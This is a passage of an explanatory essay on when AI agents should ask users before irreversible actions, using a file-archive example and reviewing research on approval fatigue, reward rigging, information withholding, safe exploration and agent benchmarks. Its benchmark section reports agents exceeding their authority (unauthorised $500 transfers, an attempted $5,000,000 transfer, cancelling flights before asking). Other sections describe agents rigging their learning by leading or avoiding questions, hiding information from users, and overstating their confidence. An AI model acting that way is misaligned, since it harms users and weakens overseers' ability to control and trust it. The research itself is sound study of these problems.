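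Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think habit explains the change better than justified trust alone, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back their comments most. The typical wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute to a growing backlog.

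### A careless yes to the archive

Suppose a user who wants to keep the archive approves its deletion anyway with probability ε, and a user who would welcome the deletion always approves it. Asking then prevents a fraction 1 − ε of the mistaken deletions, so by the earlier formula for imperfect questions, asking and obeying the answer is worth 8 − 20ε.

| Wrong deletions approved (ε) | Value of asking and obeying | Comparison |
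|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | A truthful answer |
| 0.23 | 3.4 | About the same as hiding the archive for 30 days |
| 0.353 | 0.94 | Rate for the timesheet when people approved every action |
| 0.4 | 0 | The same as never deleting |
| 0.864 | −9.28 | Average rate in Anthropic's study |
| 0.95 | −11 | The same as deleting without asking |

The last two values are illustrations, not predictions about archives, because someone who approves a dangerous command in a test environment might check more carefully before approving the deletion of their own files. But the argument for asking first weakens quickly as users approve more wrong deletions. In the table, the reversible trial is better once they approve more than about 23 per cent of them, and above 40 per cent the assistant should leave the archive alone.

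An assistant that knew ε wouldn't have to follow the user's answer. At ε = 0.864, a "yes" lowers the probability that the user wants the archive only from 10 to 8.8 per cent, still above the break-even point of about 5 per cent. The assistant should therefore keep the archive whatever the user says, which makes the question worthless. In Horvitz's scheme, the range in which asking is best shrinks from 0.5–90 per cent to about 3.7–4.9 per cent.

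Fatigue therefore does not justify acting without permission on an archive with a 10 per cent chance of being wanted. If the answer is unreliable, the assistant should keep the archive or hide it. Acting without asking makes sense for the temporary files, where the assistant is almost certain to be right or a mistake would do little harm.

Anthropic's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much needless questions reduce the value of a later one. The testers' success rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 requests. If a user's attention to the archive question fell by the same amount, the question would lose 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 of its value. Suppose each of the 50 earlier requests took a tenth of the effort of a question about the archive, for a total of 5. The lost attention would outweigh this wasted effort only if three or more serious questions followed.

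### Fewer and larger questions

People who favour asking first can accept much of this and change how the agent asks. The agent could, for example, seek approval for a whole plan: "I will clear the duplicate files, move the photographs to the external drive and permanently delete the 2019 archive." The user reads one message at a natural pause and can see what each step is for. Because the plan names the archive, the agent doesn't have to guess whether a vague instruction covers it. But if the agent later finds that it needs to delete something else, it must ask again.

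The assistant can also batch its questions. Suppose each interruption costs 0.8, and reading about one folder costs 0.2. Asking about 20 folders separately costs 20, while asking about them in a single list costs 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.8. If the archive is on the list and the user skims, ε might rise from 0.05 to 0.25, which adds 4 and brings the total to 8.8, still well below 20. Listing the other 19 folders together and asking about the archive separately is better still, because it costs 5.6 and keeps the user's attention on the archive.

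Designers can also help users tell which requests deserve attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and a way to undo the action afterwards. The agent would then wait for an answer only before steps like permanent deletion.

Yan's participants set rules in advance, which should also reduce the number of questions, but they put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked every overstepping action and no necessary one, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. They had fewer requests than the people who approved everything, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time after including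 the time spent setting rules.

Yan proposes that after repeated approvals, an agent could suggest a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to finish, not because they want the agent to decide for them in future. Without the confirmation step, the agent could treat those approvals as lasting permission.

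An agent can also check whether anyone is reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. If a user approves three out of ten planted deletions of important files, a rough estimate of ε is 0.3. Asking about the archive is then worth 2, so the assistant should hide the archive instead. Planted requests also take up the user's attention, so the agent can't use many of them.

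### Guessing from other users

An agent can avoid questions altogether by assuming that a user wants what similar people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the trade-off. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences about a task, such as the style of an email. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference independently departs from the group's taste with probability p. A language model asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrongly, the user's utility is

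U = n − k − B

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. The model knows the size of each group and the value of p, but can learn which group a user belongs to only by asking about individual preferences.

With ten preferences, p = 0.1 and equally large groups, a model that asks nothing gets half the preferences wrong, for an average utility of 5. A single question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average to 7.38. A second question would lower the average, because asking it would take away more utility than the answer would add.

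Now suppose 90 per cent of users belong to one group. Without asking, the model can assume that everyone does, and the average utility is 8.2. Asking one question and guessing from the answer would lower the average to 7.38, so asking nothing is the best policy on average. But it gives users in the majority 9 and those with unusual preferences 1, whereas the question would have given both groups 7.38.

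Park and colleagues also consider a designer who gives extra weight to users who do badly. When p is small, the best number of questions rises at first as that weight increases, but eventually falls. If the designer cares only about the worst-off user, questions don't help, because whether the model asks many questions or none, some user may differ from it on every preference it guesses and get 0.

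The model doesn't include fatigue, since it assigns the same burden to every question, and it treats all wrong guesses as equally harmful. The bias against unusual users can be much more serious when a deletion is permanent. If only one user in 1,000 wants an archive like this one, an assistant that goes by the average deletes it without asking, and the user who needed it loses 200.

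## Whether people's answers can be relied on

Approval fatigue makes people careless, but even a user who reads every question closely can give an unreliable answer. They may not yet know whether they want the archive, or may not understand what deleting it would do. The assistant may also influence the answer by how it asks, or leave out something the user needs to know. All of these problems lower s, the share of mistakes that a question catches, but they have different remedies.

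### Preferences that form during the question

Psychologists have long doubted that people know what they want from the start, which assistance games assume. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue in *The Construction of Preference* that people often form their preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Two ways of asking that should produce the same answer can therefore produce systematically different ones.

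Griffin, Liu and Khan (2005) describe a well-known case that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. People often choose one gamble over another, yet pay more for the second when they price the two separately. Typically, the first offers a good chance of a modest prize and the second a small chance of a large one. Similarly, a user asked to choose between the archive and some free space might choose the space, but name a high price if asked what storing the archive for a year is worth to them. An assistant that asked only one of these questions wouldn't discover the conflict.

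Preferences formed in this way may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found evidence that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, and that these preferences do not constrain their later decisions. For example, a user with a full disk may care a great deal about space for ten minutes but hardly at all a week later.

One remedy is to ask a second question in different terms and delete the archive only if the user favours deletion both times. Suppose a user who would regret losing the archive has a 0.2 probability of mistakenly favouring deletion on each question, while a user who wouldn't miss it always favours deletion. Asking one question is then worth 4. After deducting a penalty for the second question, asking both is worth about 6.3 if the two mistakes are independent, but only about 3.1 if the user makes the same mistake both times.

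### People who learn from results

Some people can't say what they want until they have tried the alternatives. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a robot that helps such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose average rewards are unknown at the start. Each round of the assistive version has three steps:

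1. The person suggests an option, based on the results so far.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option the robot picked and what reward it brought. The robot doesn't see the reward.

If the person already knows which option is best and usually suggests it, the robot can follow their most frequent suggestion, and its total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The same method can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose a user first tries working without the archive on one of the few days when they need it. They conclude that they can't manage without it and ask for it every day. A robot that follows their most frequent request will never test that conclusion. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can settle permanently on the worse option when the person always suggests whatever has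 worked best so far.

A better robot tries every option at ever longer intervals and otherwise chooses the one the person has suggested most often. Its average loss per round approaches zero as long as the person suggests the option with the best average results more often than any other.

The researchers also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner. Each game had four options and lasted 50 rounds. In every round, each option gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

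| How the simulated person learns | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still prove good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
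| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew the best option did harm in four cases out of five. The largest gain came when the person repeated choices that succeeded and switched after failures. That is a poor strategy for someone acting alone, but the robot can infer from it exactly how the last round went. A user who reports clearly on each result may therefore be easier to help than one who chooses more cleverly but reveals less.

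In another version, the robot could either act or let the person act. It learned to first try the options for the person's benefit, then watch what the person chose, and then settle on the option that seemed best. It tried the options first only when it treated the person as a learner.

A trial can provide information that a question can't, because the user doesn't know the answer before the trial. If the user replies "I don't know" and the assistant keeps the archive, asking has a value of −1, while hiding the archive for 30 days still has a value of 3.41.

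The model has two important limits. Its people were simulated by simple programs, and Chan and colleagues found that a robot that was wrong about how a person learns could do harm. Each round also starts afresh, so a bad option harms the person only in that round. Permanent deletion has lasting effects, so an assistant can safely explore this way only through reversible trials.

### Proposals that people can judge

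A user may know what they want but misjudge what an action will do. If the assistant knows that a monthly report depends on an archive, it can say so when it asks about the archive, so the user doesn't have to remember. Explaining the consequences is harder when an action has many of them. A programmer may reject a large code rewrite because checking it would take too long, even if it is an improvement.

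Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study how an assistant should choose proposals when some are hard to evaluate. In their model, the probability that the user accepts a proposal is

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)])

Here ΔV is how much better the proposed state is for the user, and d is its distance from the present state. The function g converts distance into difficulty of checking, ρ is how strongly that difficulty counts against a proposal, and κ is how decisively the user responds to the difference between ΔV and ρ·g(d). The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability, which is above one half when ΔV exceeds ρ·g(d).

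The assistant can learn ρ from the user's responses, but the proposals the user is most likely to accept are not the most informative. Suppose ΔV = d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The user is then more likely than not to accept any proposal at a distance below 2, but the response reveals most about ρ at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts only about 17 per cent of the time. Very small changes reveal little because anyone can check them easily, and very large ones reveal little because the user almost always refuses them. The assistant can therefore use refusals to learn that it should make smaller proposals, provided it doesn't take every refusal as a sign that the user dislikes the goal.

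Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each possible response. In one simulation, a shared path split into four branches, and the assistant had five proposals to bring the user to the end of their preferred branch. When proposals were hard to check, the planner succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs. The best competing planner, which also learned about the user but looked only one proposal ahead, succeeded in 21.5 per cent. The advantage disappeared when checking was easier.

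A second simulation allowed only two proposals. The planner always began with a small step to find out which goal the user preferred, and it succeeded in 81.5 per cent of runs. Another version planned just as far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response. It went straight for a goal and succeeded in 55.5 per cent of runs.

These tests favoured the planner because the simulated users followed the same formula that it assumed. Under that formula, people also refuse what they can't easily check, whereas most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. With users like these testers, an assistant should correct in the opposite direction by treating a quick "yes" to a complicated plan as weak evidence. Either way, it helps to break the plan into steps that the user can check, with the deletion of the archive as a separate step.

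### When asking changes the answer

The wording of a question can push the user towards one answer. Suppose the assistant can ask neutrally, "Should I keep or delete the 2019 archive?", or say, "These files are only taking up space, so shall I delete them?" Everyone answers the neutral question truthfully, but half of the users who want the archive agree to the leading one. Suppose also that the assistant treats whatever the user says as the truth, so it credits itself with 10 for every deletion the user approves. Leaving out the cost of asking, the two questions compare as follows:

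| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say "delete" | 90% | 95% |
| Value by the assistant's own count | 9 | 9.5 |
| Value to the user | 9 | −1 |

The assistant will choose the leading question, without any intention to deceive, because that question scores higher on the only measure it has.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process of this kind riggable. Let h be a history of the agent's actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, at every stage, the expected value

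Σₕ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π that the agent might follow. In the archive example, the weight on "unwanted" averages 0.9 under one policy and 0.95 under the other, so the assistant can rig the result.

Their main example is a child who asks their mother whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts her first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1. The researchers turned this into a small gridworld in which each step subtracts 0.1 from the total, and they treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary agent with one that pursued whichever career the mother would name if asked.

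| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row raises the most serious concern about asking first. The ordinary agent avoids the question because an honest answer would commit it to a goal that earns less reward. An assistant that scored itself the same way might also avoid asking about the archive.

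An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent receives a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the reward if the other side wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

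Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. They call a process uninfluenceable if the agent learns about its goal only by discovering facts about its environment that its actions can't change. An assistance game meets this condition when the person's preferences are fixed and the agent's model of the person is right. An assistant that knew how people respond to the leading question would calculate that after the answer "delete" there was still a 5.3 per cent chance that the user wanted the archive. That is above the break-even point, so it would keep the archive whatever the user said. The leading question would then have no value, so the assistant would ask the neutral one.

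For other learning processes, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to what would have happened without the agent's influence. For example, designers could tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but that would be no evidence of what the person would have written. But someone must define all this precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, yet users will want to correct their assistants as they go.

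*One-step hypothetical preferences*, a forum post, suggests the simpler approach of asking short questions before any other attempt to influence the person, so that the answer stays close to their first reaction. According to the post, different wordings will still produce contradictory answers, but the pattern of contradictions should be informative. For the archive, the assistant could ask the neutral question before mentioning the benefits of free space.

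Wording a question carefully can't correct for influence that began months earlier. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems now shape which futures people find desirable and attainable, especially in choices such as a career. One of the paper's cases is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems and promised him a publishing contract that didn't exist. If the chatbot had then asked him whether he wanted to be a published poet, he might have sincerely said yes, but its influence would have been part of the reason.

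Ji also points out that some experiences change what people value, so nobody can fully judge them in advance. Ji says systems should be honest about the limits of their predictions and help repair the loss when a path they recommended fails. The argument is philosophical, without experiments, so it doesn't establish how often such influence occurs. But it exposes a gap in the uninfluenceable condition, which stops an agent from influencing what it learns about a preference but not from changing the preference itself.

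### Withholding information for the person's benefit

People can also answer badly because the assistant has kept something from them. Systems trained on human ratings have a reason to do this, since hiding an error can earn a better rating. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an assistant that shares the person's goal can have reason to withhold information. The paper defines observation interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects and immediate reward. It identifies three reasons an assistant might do this.

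The first reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on something that only it knows. Suppose a person is choosing which of ten versions of a program to install, and only the assistant can see which ones will work with their other software. If it can't tell them, its best option is to hide the incompatible versions. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can communicate it freely, provided the person responds as well as possible.

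An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person prefers. In the paper's example, there are two main types of computer, and someone has to choose between two computers of the same type that differ only in a minor feature. The assistant disguises one as the other type, because the person's choice will then show which type to use for later jobs. This is unnecessary if the assistant and the person can communicate freely, or if the person uses their choices to signal what the assistant needs to know.

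The last reason to withhold information is human error. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when the options differ more in value. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command, and the difference in value is either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the actual difference. A short summary shows only which setting is better, so the person chooses based on the average difference, 4. For one level of human error, the person gains 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they make more mistakes when they know the difference is small. This reason disappears when the person never makes mistakes and the assistant has no private information, but it doesn't weaken steadily as people become more reliable. In this example, withholding the manual helps only if the person is reliable enough.

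The researchers also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of what the person saw. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding everything it could, which in effect made the choice for them. When the person was more rational, hiding a lot did harm because it destroyed information that only the person had.

All of this withholding benefits the person because the assistant shares their goal and acts optimally, but a real assistant may do neither. Leaving files under a legal hold off a list of folders the user could delete is helpful. But if the assistant wrongly believes nobody wants the archive and leaves it off a list of files it is about to delete, the user has no chance to object. The assistant can reduce this risk by stating the rule it used to shorten the list and letting the user open the full version. Emmons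 and colleagues' results support this remedy, since a person who knows the rule can also learn from what is missing.

### Judging before and after

Those who favour asking first can reply that undoing relies on the same fallible person to recognise the mistake. Unreliable answers therefore count against asking only if people judge better after the action than before it. If asking beforehand and seeing the result each reveal 60 per cent of mistakes, asking is worth 0 and undoing 0.7, so neither helps much. If seeing the result reveals 90 per cent instead, undoing is worth 6.55.

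Seeing the result helps with some of these problems more than others. After a month without the archive, the user has experience they lacked before, and a failed report shows them a consequence they overlooked. But an assistant that withheld information before the deletion may keep withholding it afterwards, and a user whose wishes it has influenced may approve of the result for the same reason they approved of the plan. People also construct their later judgements, so a leading question such as "Aren't you glad to have the space?" can influence them as much after the deletion as before it.

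Whether people's answers can be relied on depends on how the answers they give before an action compare with their judgements after it. Chan et al., Zhu et al. and Emmons et al. simulated the people in their experiments, so their results don't provide this comparison for real users. Researchers could make the comparison using several thousand old folders whose owners agree to take part. They would ask the owners about a random half of the folders, then hide all the folders for several months whatever the answers, keeping copies and restoring any folder on request. At the end, they would show owners each of their folders, with a record of any program that had tried to use it, and ask for a final judgement.

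Researchers can estimate s from the half of the folders they asked about, by taking the folders that owners finally say they want and calculating the share that owners had earlier asked to keep. They can estimate d from the other half, as the share of finally wanted folders that owners noticed were missing and wanted back. If owners finally want more folders in one half than in the other, the early question has probably changed their judgement. By conventional statistical standards, distinguishing an s of 80 per cent from a d of 90 per cent would take about 200 wanted folders in each half, or about 2,000 folders in each half if people want one in ten.

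If d were 90 per cent, asking about an archive with the original payoffs would be better than undoing only if s were above about 93 per cent. If the archive's temporary absence caused harm worth 15, s would only need to be above 86 per cent.

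## Whether an agent can tell when it must ask

Even a careful, truthful user can't protect the archive if the assistant never asks about it. The assistant has to recognise that it should ask before this deletion, possibly without having seen a similar one go wrong.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. It can't learn by trial and error, because a wrong choice is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

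*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a numerical example. In one world, action a earns 1 per step and action b leads to a trap that earns 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that takes action a first with probability q loses, on average, a share 1 − q of the available reward in the first world and q in the second, so in at least one of the worlds it loses half or more, however long it runs.

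The archive is an easier case because the assistant can safely keep it, unless a full disk would stop tonight's backup.

Curiosity makes the problem worse. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as their situation allows in any computable environment. Such an agent can never stop experimenting, because one more attempt at something might unlock the highest reward forever. If an experiment it keeps repeating has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless the agent really can get near-maximal reward forever, it will eventually either be destroyed or lose access to the situations in which it could be destroyed.

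Theorists have usually avoided the difficulty by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake, or that it knows in advance which actions are catastrophic. Others judge the agent only against what it could still achieve from its current position. By that standard, an assistant that has deleted the only copy of an archive can still score perfectly afterward. The remaining option is to let the agent ask for help.

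### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. At any step, it can query a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. The agent never observes its rewards, so it learns only from these demonstrations. At each step:

1. A default policy, learned from earlier demonstrations, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks back at the unfamiliar situations in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. It finds the one most similar to the present situation.
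3. If the distance to that situation is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise, it follows the default policy.

The agent also asks at random from time to time, which keeps improving the default policy.

If the default policy proposes deleting the archive, the assistant looks for the most similar item that the user chose to delete when asked. A nearly identical archive that the user kept doesn't count in favour of deletion. The rule doesn't use an estimate of whether the user wants the archive, so it can prompt a question even if the assistant's prior wrongly gives zero probability to the user wanting it.

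The method depends on an assumption called local generalisation, which says that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in situation s, and πᵐ(s) for the mentor's action there. Then, for any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

The left side is the change in safety from using the lesson of s′ in s. It is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

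Plaut and colleagues' proof turns a simple learning problem into the hard one in three stages, which they call reductions. They start with a learner that sees the mentor's choice after every step and convert it into one that sees only a random sample of those choices. This learner makes more mistakes, but they can bound the number. They then add the familiarity check. Any mistake that gets past the check copies something the mentor did in a situation no farther away than ε, so it adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. Finally, without changing the algorithm, they prove that any method with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor must also earn nearly as much reward.

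As the number of steps T grows, the agent's average reward per step therefore approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible mistakes and an unlimited number of possible situations.

### How the number of questions grows

The guarantee gives little indication of how soon the agent can stop asking. That depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more examples to cover the space. If ε is a tenth of the width of the space, covering a one-dimensional space takes about ten examples, while covering a ten-dimensional space takes about ten billion.

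With the best balance that Plaut and colleagues found, the bound on queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Dimensions (n) | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures come from an upper bound, so an agent in a favourable environment might ask much less. But comparing folders by size, age, owner, file type and recent use already involves five dimensions, and if an agent asked at a third of its steps, its user would soon stop paying attention.

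Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of demonstrations before it starts, so that it needn't cover the whole space with its own questions. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that the agent can measure exactly how far its present situation is from earlier ones, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. The theorem therefore shows only that an agent can learn safely if it can already recognise unfamiliar situations.

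### What the mentor has to do

Kosoy's agent can ask far less often because it faces a simpler world, with a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses. It samples a hypothesis and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If not, it lets the advisor decide.

Over about a million steps, the number of delegations is around 32, again ignoring constants. The constants matter, though, because going from ten hypotheses to a thousand multiplies the bound by more than 2,000.

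The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. An advisor who acts almost at random among safe options could therefore be good enough for the agent to learn to do as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues allow their mentor to make any kind of mistake, but they promise less, because an agent that learns from a careless mentor may be just as careless.

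*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent. The agent takes its most probable models of the world, adding them until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It also randomly samples one model of the world and one of its mentor, and defers to the mentor if, under those models, the mentor would do better by a sufficient margin.

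Suppose β is 95 per cent. At the original odds, the assistant gives "unwanted" a probability of only 90 per cent, so it must also consider the possibility that the user wants the archive. The worst result of deletion is then −200, so it won't delete the archive without asking. If there is only a 2 per cent chance that the user wants the archive, "unwanted" has a probability of 98 per cent, which exceeds β. The assistant then ignores the other possibility and deletes the archive without asking, even though a truthful answer would be worth 4. It would do the same if the loss were 200,000, because the cut-off depends only on probability. A designer can raise β, but this makes the agent more timid.

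The method's main attraction is a theorem about unprecedented events. For any kind of event within a chosen level of complexity, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never be the first to cause that event, even if they haven't described it in advance. If no report has ever failed because of a deletion, for example, the agent will probably not cause the first such failure, though the mentor might. The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true environment. Cohen and Hutter can make that a mild assumption by including an enormous range of models, but the calculation then becomes intractable.

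All three methods use a mentor who acts, whereas most real assistants ask a person to approve the actions they propose. This difference can matter because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. A user who would never type the command to delete the archive might still click "yes" when the assistant suggests it.

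Demonstrations take more of the user's time. Suppose the user always handles the archive correctly in person, but the time this takes counts as a loss of 5 instead of 1. Handing over the decision is then worth 4. Asking for approval is worth 8 if the user always answers correctly, but less than 4 if they approve more than 20 per cent of wrong deletions.

### What language-model agents notice

Language models have no explicit map of familiar situations, so researchers have to test whether they notice a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task, while the other version differed in a single detail that gave it a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing parameter or two contradictory records. An agent that always acts gets no pairs right, and one that decides at random whether to act gets at most a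 quarter of them right.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and correctly held back on 59.1 per cent of those they should not have. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at carrying out tasks, and it held back correctly 79.0 per cent of the time. The test predates several models, including GPT-6 Astra.

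The models weren't noticeably more careful on tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They held back correctly on 58.5 per cent of those tasks, and on 61.8 per cent of tasks that only called for a report. Some of the changes would have been reversible, so this is indirect evidence about irreversible steps. But on the high-stakes tasks, the share of pairs that each model got right ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent.

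In some test runs, agents exceeded their authority without asking. A user told the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory rebooking instructions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In another task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but still made unauthorised transfers of $500. In another, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. Nobody lost money in these tests, but the 290 reports of damaged files discussed earlier show that agents also cause harm in real use.

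An agent can also hold back without asking anything. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent avoided the critical action but gave no clear refusal or request for clarification. This keeps the archive safe, but the user doesn't learn that the agent needs a decision.

In the archive example, suppose the assistant has probability z of recognising that it needs to ask, and deletes the archive if it fails to recognise this. With a truthful user, its expected value is 8z − 11(1 − z), or 19z − 11, which is positive only when z is above about 58 per cent. At the models' average recognition rate of 59.1 per cent, the expected value would be about 0.2, barely better than never deleting anything. At Opus 4.7's rate of 79 per cent, it would be about 4. The benchmark's tasks differ from the archive example, so these values only illustrate how much the expected value depends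 on recognising the need to ask.

### Noticing a problem and acting anyway

Many failures happen even though the agent has the information it needs. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in simple grid worlds. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, they questioned models and examined their internal activity, and found that the models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them.

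If an agent has access to the information it needs, a better procedure may help it use that information. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent stops before every action that would change something and predicts the action's intended effect. The agent then lists specific ways it could be wrong and tests them against what it has seen or with further read-only steps. It goes ahead only if no objection survives. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, the success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative with the model's thinking mode on, and 25.2 points higher with it off.

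Before deleting the archive, an assistant that followed this procedure might suspect that some program still uses it and search the scheduled jobs for its name. It could then find the monthly report without the user remembering it. But the results measure task success, and an agent that checks facts this way may still not ask about a preference that isn't in any file.

Explicit permission to stop can help too. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit in 144 high-stakes scenarios, and reports that selective quitting made agents safer. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's choices between asking and acting. Quitting is more drastic than asking, however, because it ends the task.

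### Confidence and error

A designer might have the agent ask whenever its confidence is low. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, another copy of the same model inspected it and estimated the chance it was correct. In a separate condition, the model made its estimate before any work began.

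| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | Ranking score, before | Ranking score, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Estimates made beforehand seemed slightly more useful, perhaps because a plausible solution reassures the reviewer, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

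Overconfidence on its own is fairly easy to correct. If a model estimates a 73 per cent chance of success but succeeds 35 per cent of the time, a designer can scale its estimates down, and Kaddour and colleagues show that this works well on average for GPT-5.2-Codex. But scaling can't fix estimates that rank cases poorly. If an assistant gives every folder the same estimate, the corrected estimate might be 10 per cent for each, and the assistant will ask about all of them or none.

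Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70 per cent likely to succeed fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failures than for successes, which suggests better judgement as well as more caution, but those differences could be due to chance. Estimates made partway through a task were less helpful. Claude's confidence fell during 97 per cent of its runs, but by nearly the same amount whether or not the run succeeded.

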